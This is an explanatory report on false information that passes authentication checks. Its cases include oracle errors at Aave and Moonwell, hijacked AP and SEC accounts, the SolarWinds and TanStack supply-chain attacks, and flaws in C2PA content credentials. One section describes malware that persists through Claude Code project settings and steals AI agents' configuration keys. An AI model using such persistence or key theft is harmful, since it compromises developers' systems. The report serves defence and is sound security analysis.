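Aave's code allowed the reference rate to rise by no more than 3% every three days, so the program could raise it only part of the way to the intended value. The date had no such limit, and the program set it to seven days earlier, as planned. The cap therefore allowed for a week's growth from a rate that was far too low for that date. The resulting cap was below the true rate, and Aave used the cap instead.

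The old rate had been harmless while it carried its old date. The figures imply a growth allowance of roughly 9% a year, so a rate of 1.1572 recorded a year earlier would have permitted a cap of about 1.26, comfortably above the true rate. The update made the stored rate more accurate but also made it look much more recent than it was. An AI agent could make the same mistake by refreshing the date on a stored note without checking the contents.

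Borrowers with less than about 2.9% to spare appeared to have too little collateral. Liquidators took 10,938 wstETH, worth about $26 million, from 34 accounts. They gained roughly 499 ether, 382 of it from buying collateral at the false price and most of the rest from the usual liquidation bonuses. Aave was left with no unpaid loans. It recovered about 141 ether and promised to compensate the borrowers, using its treasury for the remainder.

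LlamaRisk, a separate risk-assessment group funded in part by Aave, says in *Post-Mortem* (2026) that it noticed the unusual liquidations within minutes and alerted Aave's other contractors. The update had passed the check on how fast the reference rate could rise. Nobody had checked whether the resulting cap was above the current exchange rate, though both numbers were available. LlamaRisk argues that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have revealed the fault every time.

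The two firms disagree about the cause. Chaos Labs blamed a mismatch between its program and Aave's code, but denied that the design of either was at fault. LlamaRisk replied that the 3% limit was fixed and public, so the program should have allowed for it. LlamaRisk had an interest in the matter, since it was asking for the power to co-sign future updates, but its explanation is more convincing. Chaos Labs later accepted responsibility as the operator and said it would add a check to stop any update from pushing the cap below the current rate plus a margin for growth.

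Chaos Labs also pointed to its record of thousands of safe updates to Aave's settings and about two years in which the cap had caused no false alarms. That record was a weak guide here because, according to LlamaRisk, this was the new program's first update, although its operator was genuine and had the authority to run it. LlamaRisk added that outsiders could see the values that reached the blockchain but could not inspect the software that produced them.

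### Moonwell's billion-dollar token and one-dollar token

Moonwell, a smaller lending system, had two price errors within four months, one far too high and the other far too low. In November 2025 the Chainlink feed it used valued one wrsETH, a token backed by ether, at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion, when it was worth close to one ether. Within 30 seconds an attacker began borrowing huge amounts against the token, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. The attacker made about $1 million.

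This looks like a wrong measurement, although the same site later called it a misconfiguration, which would make it a wrong entry. In either case, the value came from the genuine feed and was so absurd that a crude upper limit would have caught it. OpenZeppelin (2021), a guide for programmers who use price feeds, had already listed "What if it is absurdly large?" among the first questions to ask.

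The second error, in February 2026, was a wrong entry in Moonwell's own settings. The system priced cbETH, another token backed by ether, at just over a dollar when its market price was around $2,200. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reported that bots and people rushed to exploit the difference, leaving Moonwell with $1.78 million in unpaid loans. One cbETH is worth slightly more than one ether, so the software probably treated the exchange rate against ether as a price in dollars. If so, the original number was correct, but Moonwell's settings assigned it the wrong unit.

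OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, names the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author of the faulty code. The security auditor who first blamed the model later softened the criticism, saying that senior developers could have made the same mistake, and faulted Moonwell for inadequate testing. Lending code and trading bots then acted on the false price, and there is no sign that a language model read the price and relied on it.

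### Hawaii's missile alert

People can send false information through authenticated channels just as quickly. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The Federal Communications Commission found that a supervisor had started an unannounced exercise by playing staff a recorded message that included both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill." One officer thought the message was real and sent the public alert.

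The national alert system accepts messages only from authorised agencies, which sign them with a digital certificate, so it accepted this one. The agency's software also asked the officer whether he was sure, and he was, because he believed an attack was under way. The question could catch an accidental click but not a mistaken belief, and no second person had to approve the message.

Within about three minutes of the warning, state officials had confirmed with the US military's Pacific Command that nobody had launched a missile. The agency posted a denial on social media at 8:20, but it had no correction prepared for the alert system and did not send one to phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning. Until then, the false message was better authenticated than the true one, so an agent that ranked sources only by authentication would have continued to believe the false message.

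### A health report with references to missing studies

In May 2025 the White House published a report on children's health by its Make America Healthy Again Commission. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the studies it cited did not appear to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist listed as the author of one of them, said she had not written it. A White House spokesperson called it a formatting problem, and the government replaced the report with a corrected version. The Washington Post found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker associated with OpenAI's tools, which suggests somebody had used a chatbot to compile them.

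A reader who downloaded the first version from the White House website had the authentic document, but nobody had looked up every reference before publication. The harm is hard to measure because other people and programs may have copied the false references before the correction. An AI agent searching for evidence on children's health could have found the report on a government site and cited a study that nobody had conducted.

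### Which errors a second source would have caught

A second source would have exposed most of these errors, but it had to be the right kind of source.

| Case | Kind of error | Would a second source have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compound, DAI at $1.30 | True value, wrong purpose | Uniswap did not; a wider set of exchanges might have |
| Aave, wstETH | Stale value | Yes, the current exchange rate |
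| Moonwell, wrsETH | Probably wrong measurement | Yes, almost any other price |
| Moonwell, cbETH | Wrong entry | Yes, if it gave a price in dollars |
| Hawaii | Wrong entry | Yes, Pacific Command |
| Health report | Wrong entry | Yes, the journals' own records |

Wrong measurements are the easiest errors to catch, because a second instrument or feed will seldom fail in the same way at the same time. To catch a wrong entry, the second source must not depend on that entry. If Moonwell had added another feed for cbETH's exchange rate against ether and passed it through the same faulty settings, both feeds would have produced a price of about a dollar.

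A second source exposes a stale value only if that source was updated more recently. True values used for the wrong purpose are the hardest to catch, because a second source may correctly confirm them. Ten witnesses to the trades on Coinbase Pro would have agreed that DAI had sold for $1.30, but Compound needed evidence of whether borrowers could have bought DAI for about a dollar elsewhere.

A second source can prevent this kind of damage only if the system consults it before acting on the first. LlamaRisk spotted Aave's error within minutes, after the liquidations had begun. Pacific Command could rule out a missile almost at once, but the alert had already reached people's phones. At Moonwell, the attacker needed only 30 seconds.

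## Case records: valid credentials in the wrong hands

In the cases below, intruders controlled a source's real account or its automated software release process, so what they sent out passed every authentication check.

### Two hijacked accounts

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, a post on the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account falsely said that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. Hackers had taken over the account after phishing attempts on AP's network, which try to trick staff into giving away passwords, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). The Dow Jones average of US share prices fell about 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554. Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* cited Reuters data showing that the three-minute plunge wiped $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P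 500, a broader index. Prices then quickly recovered.

AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes, and Twitter suspended the account after about 15 minutes and 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). The three-minute plunge had ended well before the suspension.

Some trading programs already read news in 2013, but it is unclear whether any of them acted on the post. Gandel (2013) reported in *Tweet Retreat* that the first high-frequency trading firms reacted 15 seconds after it appeared. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, considered that too slow for programs, which usually respond within milliseconds. He thought people made the first trades and programs that follow the market then joined in. Karppi and Crawford caution in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* that the speed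 of the crash and the secrecy of the algorithms make causal claims difficult.

The intruders did not control AP's news wire, which supplies other media. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* noted that the false report never appeared there. In the first minute, its absence was only weak evidence that the tweet was false, since a genuine report might have reached Twitter before the wire.

The other takeover involved the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. In January 2024, investors were waiting for it to decide whether to allow exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. An intruder announced the approval on the SEC's account on X, as Twitter is now called. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 and then fell by more than $2,000 after the correction, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months*. The man in the title had got a phone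 company to transfer the number linked to the account, and his accomplices used it to take over the account. The timeline published by the SEC (2024) runs as follows:

- **4:11 p.m.:** The intruder posts the false announcement.
- **4:26 p.m.:** SEC staff post a warning on the official account of the agency's chair.
- **4:42 p.m.:** Staff post a correction on the hijacked account.
- **Between 4:40 and 5:30 p.m.:** The intruder loses access.

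For up to 16 minutes, two official accounts contradicted each other, and their credentials did not show which one was right. The correction at 4:42 was no better authenticated than the false announcement, because the intruder may still have had access. But the SEC publishes its decisions on its website and uses social media only to repeat them. An agent that knew this could have checked the website and seen that no approval was posted there.

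Judging the post by its plausibility would not have helped, since the SEC did approve the funds the next day, as CyberScoop's *After hack, X claims SEC failed to use two-factor authentication* reported. An agent that reacted to the takeover by distrusting all SEC announcements would have missed the real approval.

### Signed software with hidden malicious code

The US company SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the system that turned Orion's source code into a finished program. They added a hidden way into customers' networks, and SolarWinds then signed the result as it would any other update, so the intruders did not need to steal the signing key.

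Customers began receiving the malicious updates in March 2020, and SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 had installed them. The White House later said the intruders went on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security firm FireEye, itself a victim, exposed the operation in December. Following the usual security advice to install signed updates promptly had put customers at risk.

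In May 2026, attackers similarly hijacked the release process of TanStack, a collection of free components for building websites. Developers download these components as packages from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. One of them has over 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026). An npm package can carry a build attestation, a signed record of the project and the automated process that produced it.

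Attackers ran their own code inside TanStack's release process and used that process's permissions to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within about six minutes. InfoQ (2026) noted that they never stole the project's npm publishing tokens. The malware collected other credentials from computers that installed it and used them to infect more packages. By the end of that day, Snyk had recorded at least 170 affected packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

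The attestations on TanStack's packages were valid. SLSA (2026), the project that defines the standard for them, explained that they correctly named the builder, the source repository and the release process. They could not show whether the code that ran was what TanStack's developers intended to run. Unlike in the pharmacy example, where a clerk's typing error leads the service to sign a false statement, the signed statement here was true, and users went wrong only if they took it to mean that the package was safe.

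Snyk and others described the attestations as meeting Build Level 3, the strictest level of the SLSA standard. The SLSA project replied that npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2. Level 3 requires the build platform to prevent builds from contaminating each other or accessing signing credentials, and those requirements would have blocked this attack. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the rules it quotes do forbid what happened. It accepts that even Level 3 does not guarantee that the source code was written with good intentions.

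The packages would have passed a check that they came from the expected builder. But the malicious code had broken TanStack's tests, so both release runs failed, and the packages were published anyway. Standard verification tools do not check whether a run succeeded. SLSA says an alert for packages published during failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. According to Snyk, automated analysis of the packages' behaviour flagged all 84 versions within six minutes of publication.

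### How the attack reached AI coding agents

The malware also copied itself into the project settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Snyk found that it then ran again whenever a developer used the agent in that project, even after removing the package. VentureBeat reported that it also collected AI agents' configuration files, which can hold keys to outside services. With such a key, an attacker could send requests that those services would accept as the agent's own.

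In both accounts, the software around the language model ran the malicious commands because it treated the settings file containing them as the developer's own. Neither account describes a model misled by a false statement. A model better at judging evidence would not have prevented the attack, because the commands ran without its approval.

Attackers soon repeated the method. Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) reported that in June a hijacked release process produced valid attestations for malicious versions of 32 packages from the software company Red Hat. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) counted ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid attestations. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported another case in September.

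### How a credential is withdrawn, and why it takes time

Withdrawing a credential before it expires is called revocation. It usually involves five steps:

1. Somebody notices that the credential has been stolen or misused.
2. The owner tells whoever issued it. A social media platform can then suspend the account or log the intruder out. A certification authority adds the certificate to a signed list of revoked certificates, or changes the answer that its online status service gives.
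3. Each verifier learns of the change by downloading the new list or asking the status service. Some verifiers keep an old copy of the list for hours or days, and some accept a certificate if the status service does not answer.
4. The verifier rejects new messages that use the credential. It also needs a rule for older ones, a problem that arises too when a camera maker withdraws the certificates behind published photographs. If a trusted timestamp shows that the owner signed a message before the theft, the verifier can still accept it.
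5. Anyone who acted on false messages finds out what they did and tries to undo it.

Suppose a thief with the manufacturer's key starts sending false recall replies at 9 a.m. The manufacturer notices at noon, and the certification authority updates its list at 2 p.m. If the hospital's software downloads the list only at midnight, the pharmacy's agent will accept false replies for 15 hours, including ten hours after the warning became public.

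The delays in the real cases ranged from minutes to days. These times run from the first misuse:

| Case | First warning | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| AP | Within 10 minutes | About 15 minutes, when Twitter suspended the account |
| SEC | 15 minutes | Between 29 and 79 minutes, when the intruder lost access |
| TanStack | About 30 minutes | About 100 minutes, when the project began marking the versions as unsafe |
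| Grafana Labs | 49 hours | 60 hours, when the company had replaced or suspended all the credentials it knew were affected |

The TanStack times come from the project's own account, available as traeai's *Postmortem*. Cancelling the credential would not have been enough, because the malicious packages were already on npm. TanStack could not remove most of them itself, since npm does not let authors delete a package that other packages depend on. It had to ask npm's security team to remove them, which left them available to install for hours longer.

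An owner may revoke too few credentials after an attack, as the software company Grafana Labs did. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the malware ran on the company's systems at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, about a minute after the first malicious packages appeared. The company replaced the credentials it believed the malware had exposed but missed one. Sixty hours later, an attacker used that credential and went on to copy the company's code. Grafana Labs discovered the misuse only after the attacker published a ransom demand. It refused to pay and found no sign that anyone had altered its code or entered customers' production systems.

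An owner may also delay revocation on purpose. The malware infected two OpenAI employees' computers, which had access to repositories containing certificates for signing the company's apps. On 13 May, OpenAI announced in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it would replace the certificates but would not fully revoke the old one for Mac apps until 12 June. Revoking it at once might have caused Macs to block genuine OpenAI apps. In the meantime, OpenAI had new notarisation, a separate check by Apple, blocked for apps signed with the old certificate. Macs block apps that haven't been notarised unless the user overrides the warning.

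The delay seems reasonable because OpenAI had found no misuse and promised to act sooner if it did. But for those 30 days, a fake app could have carried a valid OpenAI signature, and software that checked only the signature would have accepted it.

Revoking a stolen credential can also cause harm. Snyk found that the malware was set to delete a developer's files if it detected that a stolen credential no longer worked, so Snyk advised developers to disable that part of the malware before revoking anything.

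Waiting before trusting something new avoids part of the problem. OpenAI was introducing a setting that makes computers wait before installing newly published packages, but the two infected computers did not have it yet. Outsiders spotted the malicious TanStack packages in about half an hour, so even a one-day wait would probably have prevented the infections. But waiting would also delay urgent security fixes, and a pharmacy that waited a day before acting on a true recall could harm patients.

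### How intruders' falsehoods differ from honest errors

An intruder chooses a falsehood for its effect, unlike a clerk who mistypes a batch number by accident. Suppose a news agency's account posts 10,000 genuine messages a year, and an intruder uses it to post one false message alarming enough to move share prices. The account is almost never wrong, but if only five of the genuine messages are that alarming, one in six alarming messages is false. An agent should therefore ask how often the source is right about the kind of message an attacker would want to send.

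An intruder may also control many sources at once. In July 2020, hackers phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be from the company's IT department and persuaded four of them to hand over their log-ins, according to a summary published by NYU of a New York regulator's report. CPO Magazine reported that the hackers then took over the accounts of well-known people and companies and used many of them to promote a bitcoin scam. According to SecurityWeek, the verified accounts of Apple, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Joe Biden were among those that posted within a couple of hours, and the hackers stole about $118,000.

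A reader could have mistaken this for independent confirmation from many sources. The test for shared origins by He and Yu could have given the same wrong result, because each post came from a different account and the common cause was inside Twitter.

The same thing could happen to the pharmacy. Two independent "yes" replies, from the manufacturer and the regulator, raised the probability of a recall to about 92%. If one hosting company holds both signing keys, and there is a 1% chance that an intruder there controls both, two "yes" replies give a probability of only about 48%, assuming honest errors remain independent.

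Shutting down many sources at once also blocks genuine messages. Twitter stopped verified accounts from posting for several hours while it dealt with the attack, so their owners could not post either.

### Why a long accurate record gives little protection

Suppose a thief copies the recall service's key in January and doesn't use it until March. The pharmacy keeps receiving correct replies in January and February, just as it would if nobody had stolen the key. The replies therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 and do not change the odds that the key has been stolen. Tech Times reported that the credentials used in the Red Hat attack had been dormant for 49 days.

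A long period without a known takeover is some evidence of how often takeovers happen, but the number of correct messages in that period adds little. If takeovers occur at random and at a constant rate, three years without one shows, with 95% confidence, only that they happen less than about once a year, whether the service answered a hundred questions in that time or a million.

A good reputation also makes a credential more attractive to steal. The false posts about the White House and bitcoin moved markets because people trusted AP and the SEC.

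A source's record of accuracy is still useful because it limits the likely rate of honest error. Removing all honest errors from the recall service raised the probability of a recall, after one signed "yes", from 25% to 50%. The remaining doubt came from possible intruders. Evidence from outside the record, such as the missing announcement on the SEC's website and TanStack's failed release runs, was a better sign of a takeover.

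### What case records cannot measure

One well-documented case is enough to show that a package with a valid attestation can be malicious, and it can also show which safeguards failed, but it can't show how often attested packages are malicious. If attackers published 84 malicious versions in a year when npm received 100,000 attested versions, the rate would be about one in 1,200. With 10 million attested versions, it would be about one in 119,000. We can't tell from the case records which of these invented totals is closer to the truth, because incident reports don't cover packages that work as intended.

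Records also leave out takeovers that nobody has noticed. TanStack admitted it had been lucky, because a more careful attacker would not have broken the tests and might have gone undetected for hours longer. AP's false report was easy to disprove because reporters could ask the White House. An intruder who slightly altered one figure in a long signed report might never be caught, so the known cases probably overrepresent obvious attacks.

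The case records also leave out most attacks that authentication prevents, because failed attempts seldom make the news. They therefore cannot show whether packages with attestations are safer than those without. According to SLSA, attestations protect against impostor packages, because an attacker cannot easily produce a valid attestation from a project they do not control. An agent that ignored attestations because of the TanStack attack would lose that protection.

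## What inspection of content credentials shows

Photographs, videos and sound recordings can carry signatures too. A content credential is a signed record attached to a media file that says where the file came from and what has happened to it since. The format is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft helped to found. Anyone can check a file's credential, so outsiders have been able to test how far a valid one can be trusted.

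### The parts of a credential

The technical name for a credential is a manifest. C2PA describes in its explainer how a camera or an editing program makes one. For a photograph taken on a phone, the steps are roughly these:

1. The camera app writes assertions, which are statements about the file. They can cover when and where somebody took the picture, on what device, and whether AI was involved.
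2. The app computes a hash of the image and adds it to the record, which ties the record to that image.
3. It gathers all this into a claim and signs the claim with its private key.
4. It attaches a certificate that identifies the signer. Software that reads the file later compares the certificate with a trust list, which names the authorities whose certificates C2PA accepts.

The app or camera normally signs the content credentials. The core standard leaves out the photographer's identity to protect privacy, although extensions can add it. An agent may therefore learn which phone model was used to take a picture but not who took it, in which case it can't consider the photographer's record of honesty.

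Credentials also record edits. When someone exports a changed picture from an editing program, the program adds a new manifest to the existing ones and lists the earlier picture as an "ingredient". It also checks the ingredient's credential and records the result. A later reader usually can't repeat the check, because the file no longer contains the earlier picture. C2PA recommends adding a manifest only at significant events, such as creation or export, and requires the new manifest to show whether anything has been removed from the old ones.

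The edit history can have gaps. If someone crops a picture in a program that doesn't support credentials and then opens it in one that does, the history omits the crop. C2PA holds that whoever signs next implicitly vouches for the crop. A reader who relies on the history therefore relies mostly on the last signer.

### Checking one photograph

Suppose the pharmacy's agent receives a photograph of a leaking vial with a label for batch 4417. According to the credential, a phone's camera app took the picture at 10:12 on 3 March, and nobody has edited it. The agent's software would check it as follows:

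1. It reads the manifest and confirms that the format is correct.
2. It computes the hash of the picture it received and compares that with the hash in the manifest.
3. It tests the signature.
4. It confirms that the certificate leads back to an authority on the trust list. If somebody has configured it to do so, it also looks up whether the certificate has been revoked.
5. It passes the result to the language model, perhaps with the assertions.

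docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState*, a page of documentation for a software library that performs these checks, lists three possible results: invalid, valid and trusted. A file with no credential is a fourth case.

| Result | What the agent may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No credential | Nothing about the picture's origin | Everything |
| Invalid | It should not rely on the record | Whether the cause is forgery, a harmless later change or a damaged record |
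| Valid | Somebody with the signing key made these assertions about this file | Who that was, since the certificate may come from anywhere |
| Trusted | The same, and the certificate comes from an authority on the list | Whether the assertions are true, and whether the picture shows what it seems to show |

The library can also return "Invalid" when somebody has switched validation off, so an agent that read it as "fake" would sometimes reject a genuine picture.

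Even "trusted" describes only the record and its signer. According to C2PA's explainer, "provenance information alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true".

### Staged scenes, photographed screens and wrong dates

Someone who wanted the pharmacy to discard good stock could photograph a vial they had cracked with a hammer, or a vial from another batch relabeled as batch 4417. Every assertion in the credential would be correct, but the camera cannot distinguish a staged accident from a real one.

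A forger could also generate a picture of a leaking vial, display it on a good screen and photograph the screen. The credential would then describe a real photograph, though of a screen. Better security inside the camera does not prevent this. One example of such security is Reference Image, a mode on the iPhone 18 Pro, which Apple announced in September 2026. The mode works outside the C2PA standard. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains that the image sensor signs the raw data before it leaves the hardware. Apple's servers later check that signature, turn the data into a viewable picture with minimal processing, and sign the result.

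This blocks many ways of inserting a false image between the lens and the signature. But developers quickly objected that someone could still photograph a screen, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Apple also runs a private AI model that scores whether the raw data looks like what its sensors should produce. Gregory, who welcomes the feature and received a briefing from Apple before the launch, notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether this model looks for pictures of screens.

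Assertions can also be false by mistake. An archive adding credentials to thousands of old photographs might copy a wrong date from a card index. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), lists adding credentials after the content was made as one way false information can acquire a valid signature. The only defence it offers is for readers to consider who signed and how much they trust them.

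### Cameras that signed fakes

In the cases so far, the camera worked properly. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard, a service aimed mainly at media organisations and others who need a high level of trustworthiness. On 4 September, Nikon confirmed a fault, and it then suspended the service.

The photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the Nikon Z6 III sign pictures it had not taken. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he then obtained a valid signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed file was an exact digital copy of the AI picture, so this was a worse failure than if the camera had signed a photo of a screen displaying it.

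Later that month, Nikon told its users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reported this. But a camera lost its certificate only when its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, so an owner who stayed offline could keep signing pictures. The available checking tools could also look up revoked certificates but did not do so by default, so Horshack's pictures continued to pass unless somebody switched the lookup on. Under the default settings, verifiers would never have received the warning, whereas in the revocation cases described earlier they received it late.

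Withdrawing the certificates also hurt honest photographers. Nikon told them that the credentials on pictures they had already taken could no longer serve as proof of provenance, presumably because no one could tell the legitimate signatures from the fraudulent ones.

*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) announced that Google's Pixel 10 phones would attach a credential to every photograph from their camera app, and that the app had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating that C2PA defines. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) included an AI-generated image with a valid credential that identified it as an unedited photograph from that app.

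Young and colleagues explain that a chip can stop anyone from copying a signing key out of a device, but that it is much harder to stop an unauthorised program on the device from using the key. They considered this problem especially hard on personal computers, whose owners can alter any program, and "relatively tractable" on phones. Buchanan's image suggests that they were too optimistic about phones. They were more cautious about ordinary cameras that work offline, where they thought high confidence was not feasible without secure hardware.

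An independent timestamp does not always prove that a whole file existed at the stated time. A time-stamping service signs a statement that it received a particular hash at a particular time, which is meant to show that the file already existed. Buchanan (2026), in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, published an image containing the winning numbers of a lottery draw, with a valid timestamp from hours before the draw. The time-stamping service had worked correctly, but the standard allows a signer to leave parts of a file out of the hash, and those parts can change while the hash still matches.

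### Stripped and missing credentials

Screenshots drop content credentials, and some social media sites remove them when a user uploads a file. Many cameras never add them. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable provenance record until the standard becomes more common.

C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question "Should I distrust media without Content Credentials?" and advises against judging a file purely by whether it has a credential. Bayes' rule shows when a missing credential matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a picture is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and that fakes never carry a trusted credential.

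| Situation | Genuine pictures that arrive without a credential | Probability that a picture without one is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of genuine pictures have credentials | 95% | 49% |
| The supposed publisher signs 99% of its pictures | 1% | 1% |
| The same publisher, but the platform strips 90% of credentials | 90% | 47% |

In the first case, a missing credential is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. It is strong evidence if the picture is attributed to a publisher that signs nearly everything and reached the agent by a route that preserves credentials. An agent that treated a missing credential as strong evidence against a picture from social media would reject many real photographs.

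C2PA addresses stripping with what it calls durable credentials. The signer stores a copy of the credential online, and software finds it again using a watermark or a fingerprint. The watermark is imperceptible information, such as an identification number, that is hidden in the picture or sound and can survive many edits. The fingerprint is a short code computed from a picture's general appearance, so that slightly altered copies still produce the same code.

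### Which combinations gave high confidence

The Microsoft study examined how well these three methods work together. Young and colleagues considered media that a company generates and signs in a secure data centre, with a credential, a watermark and a fingerprint that all lead to the same stored record. They worked out what a checker might find after various attacks and errors. The credential check has three possible outcomes, and the watermark and fingerprint checks have five each. Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of these outcomes and rated each one.

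| Confidence | Combinations | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | The file exactly matches the hash in a credential |
| Low | 10 | The watermark is readable, but the file does not match the stored credential |
| Lowest | 18 | There is a fingerprint match, but no usable watermark |
| None | 12 | Neither the watermark nor the fingerprint leads anywhere |

In 16 of the 20 high-confidence combinations, the credential was still attached and matched the file, and the other checks made no difference. In the remaining four, the file's credential was missing or did not match, but the watermark led to a stored credential that matched. A fingerprint alone never produced high confidence, since two different pictures can share one.

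The exact match is a strict condition. If a platform strips the credential and also compresses the picture, the watermark may well survive and make it possible to recover the credential, but the hash will no longer match and confidence in the picture will drop to low.

"High confidence" means that the file is the one the signer signed and that nobody has changed the assertions. Young and colleagues call the assertions themselves accurate only where Microsoft both generated and signed the media in its own data centre. That is reasonable, because a company that generated a picture knows that it is synthetic, while a camera maker has no comparable knowledge of what was in front of the lens.

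Young and colleagues reasoned through possible cases and did not measure how often each occurs, so 20 out of 60 is not a success rate. They also expect that highly capable attackers, such as governments, could defeat all three methods.

### Reversal attacks

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. These attacks exploit how people interpret inspection results as much as they exploit technical weaknesses.

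An attacker can discredit a real photograph by using an AI tool to make a trivial change to it. The tool then adds a signed, accurate record that AI modified the picture. If a website reduces that record to a label such as "AI-generated", people may dismiss a picture of a real event because the label omits how small the change was. Young and colleagues recommend showing which part of the picture changed, together with a small copy of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

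In the opposite attack, someone replaces the record on an AI-generated picture with one that describes it as a photograph, and signs the new record with a stolen or poorly protected credential. A checker can reject the picture if somebody has reported the theft and the trust list is up to date. Otherwise, as Young and colleagues concede, even a checker that displays only high-confidence results may show the false record. They want certificates to indicate how secure the signing device was, which C2PA has begun to require. The forged Pixel image had the best available rating, so these ratings will need frequent revision.

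Either attack could mislead an AI agent. If its software shortened the credential for the photo of the leaking vial to "AI-modified: yes", the agent might ignore a true warning because someone had brightened the background. If the software shortened a false record to "camera: verified", the agent might discard good medicine.

Real pictures can also be mislabelled when no attacker is involved. In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's AI detector had described five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Five disputed images cannot establish an error rate, but they show why a detector's result should be weighed as evidence.

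Some detectors judge a file by its appearance, without a watermark or credential. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors are right about 95% of the time on images from known generators that nobody has altered to deceive them. They cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors scored below 70% on precision, the share of flagged images that are synthetic. They also point out that the better a detector becomes, the more people will trust it when it is wrong.

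To limit confusion, Young and colleagues suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results and that investigators get access to the weaker signals. This would spare most people some misleading labels, but it would also hide partial matches that might have prompted someone to look further. An agent with time to investigate should therefore probably have the same access as investigators.

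### Marking fakes and marking real pictures

Much of the disagreement over C2PA is about what it is supposed to do. Marking AI-generated content can stop deliberate deception only if nearly every generator adds marks that are nearly impossible to remove. Otherwise, a deceiver can choose a tool that adds none. Young and colleagues accept that malicious content from freely available models will not carry these marks.

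Marking genuine content is more promising because it can be useful even if only a few organisations do it. A newspaper that signs all its photographs, for example, makes it easier to refute a fake in its name. Gregory also supports marking genuine content. He and colleagues at the human rights group WITNESS began developing tools for trustworthy recording about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed genuine footage from places such as Syria as fake. Young and colleagues similarly argue that only a signature on the original file gives protection worth trusting against a false claim that the file is fake.

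The record of edits is harder to defend. Any edit breaks the exact match with the original, so software cannot confirm that a published picture is a fair version of the one the camera took. Software can compare the two pictures' fingerprints, but attackers can construct misleading matches. In practice a person has to look at both pictures, if the original is available, which takes far longer than an automatic check.

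A trustworthy record of edits also requires editing programs that users cannot tamper with. This is a serious problem for open-source software, which anyone may alter. C2PA replies that its standard is free to use and that open-source programs can implement it. That is true of the format, but it is difficult to show that a signed record of an edit is accurate when anyone can modify the program that produced it.

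Another drawback is that content credentials need a new system of authorities, trust lists and revocation for every maker of cameras and editing software. C2PA (2025) says it deliberately built on established technology, including the type of certificate that websites use. This makes the software easier to write, but it doesn't settle who removes a faulty camera from the list or how quickly checking tools receive the update, which were the problems in the Nikon case.

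A simpler system might provide most of the benefit. Cameras with secure hardware would sign what they capture, publishers would sign what they publish under their existing web addresses, and an ordinary link would lead from the published picture to the original. Someone could still use such a camera to photograph a fake image on a screen. But an agent would know which publisher vouched for a picture, and a publisher, unlike a camera app, has a track record on particular subjects. C2PA also lets publishers sign files and add their identity, so the dispute is partly over how much of the rest of the standard is worth having.

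Supporters also point to adoption. C2PA (2026) reported in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of the standard, and C2PA announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee. This shows that companies are interested, but not how many files carry credentials or how many people look at them.

### What platforms display and what agents read

A credential helps only people who see it. In February 2026, Young and colleagues made an image with Microsoft Designer, attached a credential and showed how five platforms displayed the image's origin.

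| Platform | What appeared |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | A credential icon appeared automatically, and selecting it opened the details |
| Facebook | An AI label, after the user chose to add one |
| Instagram | An AI label, after the user chose to add one |
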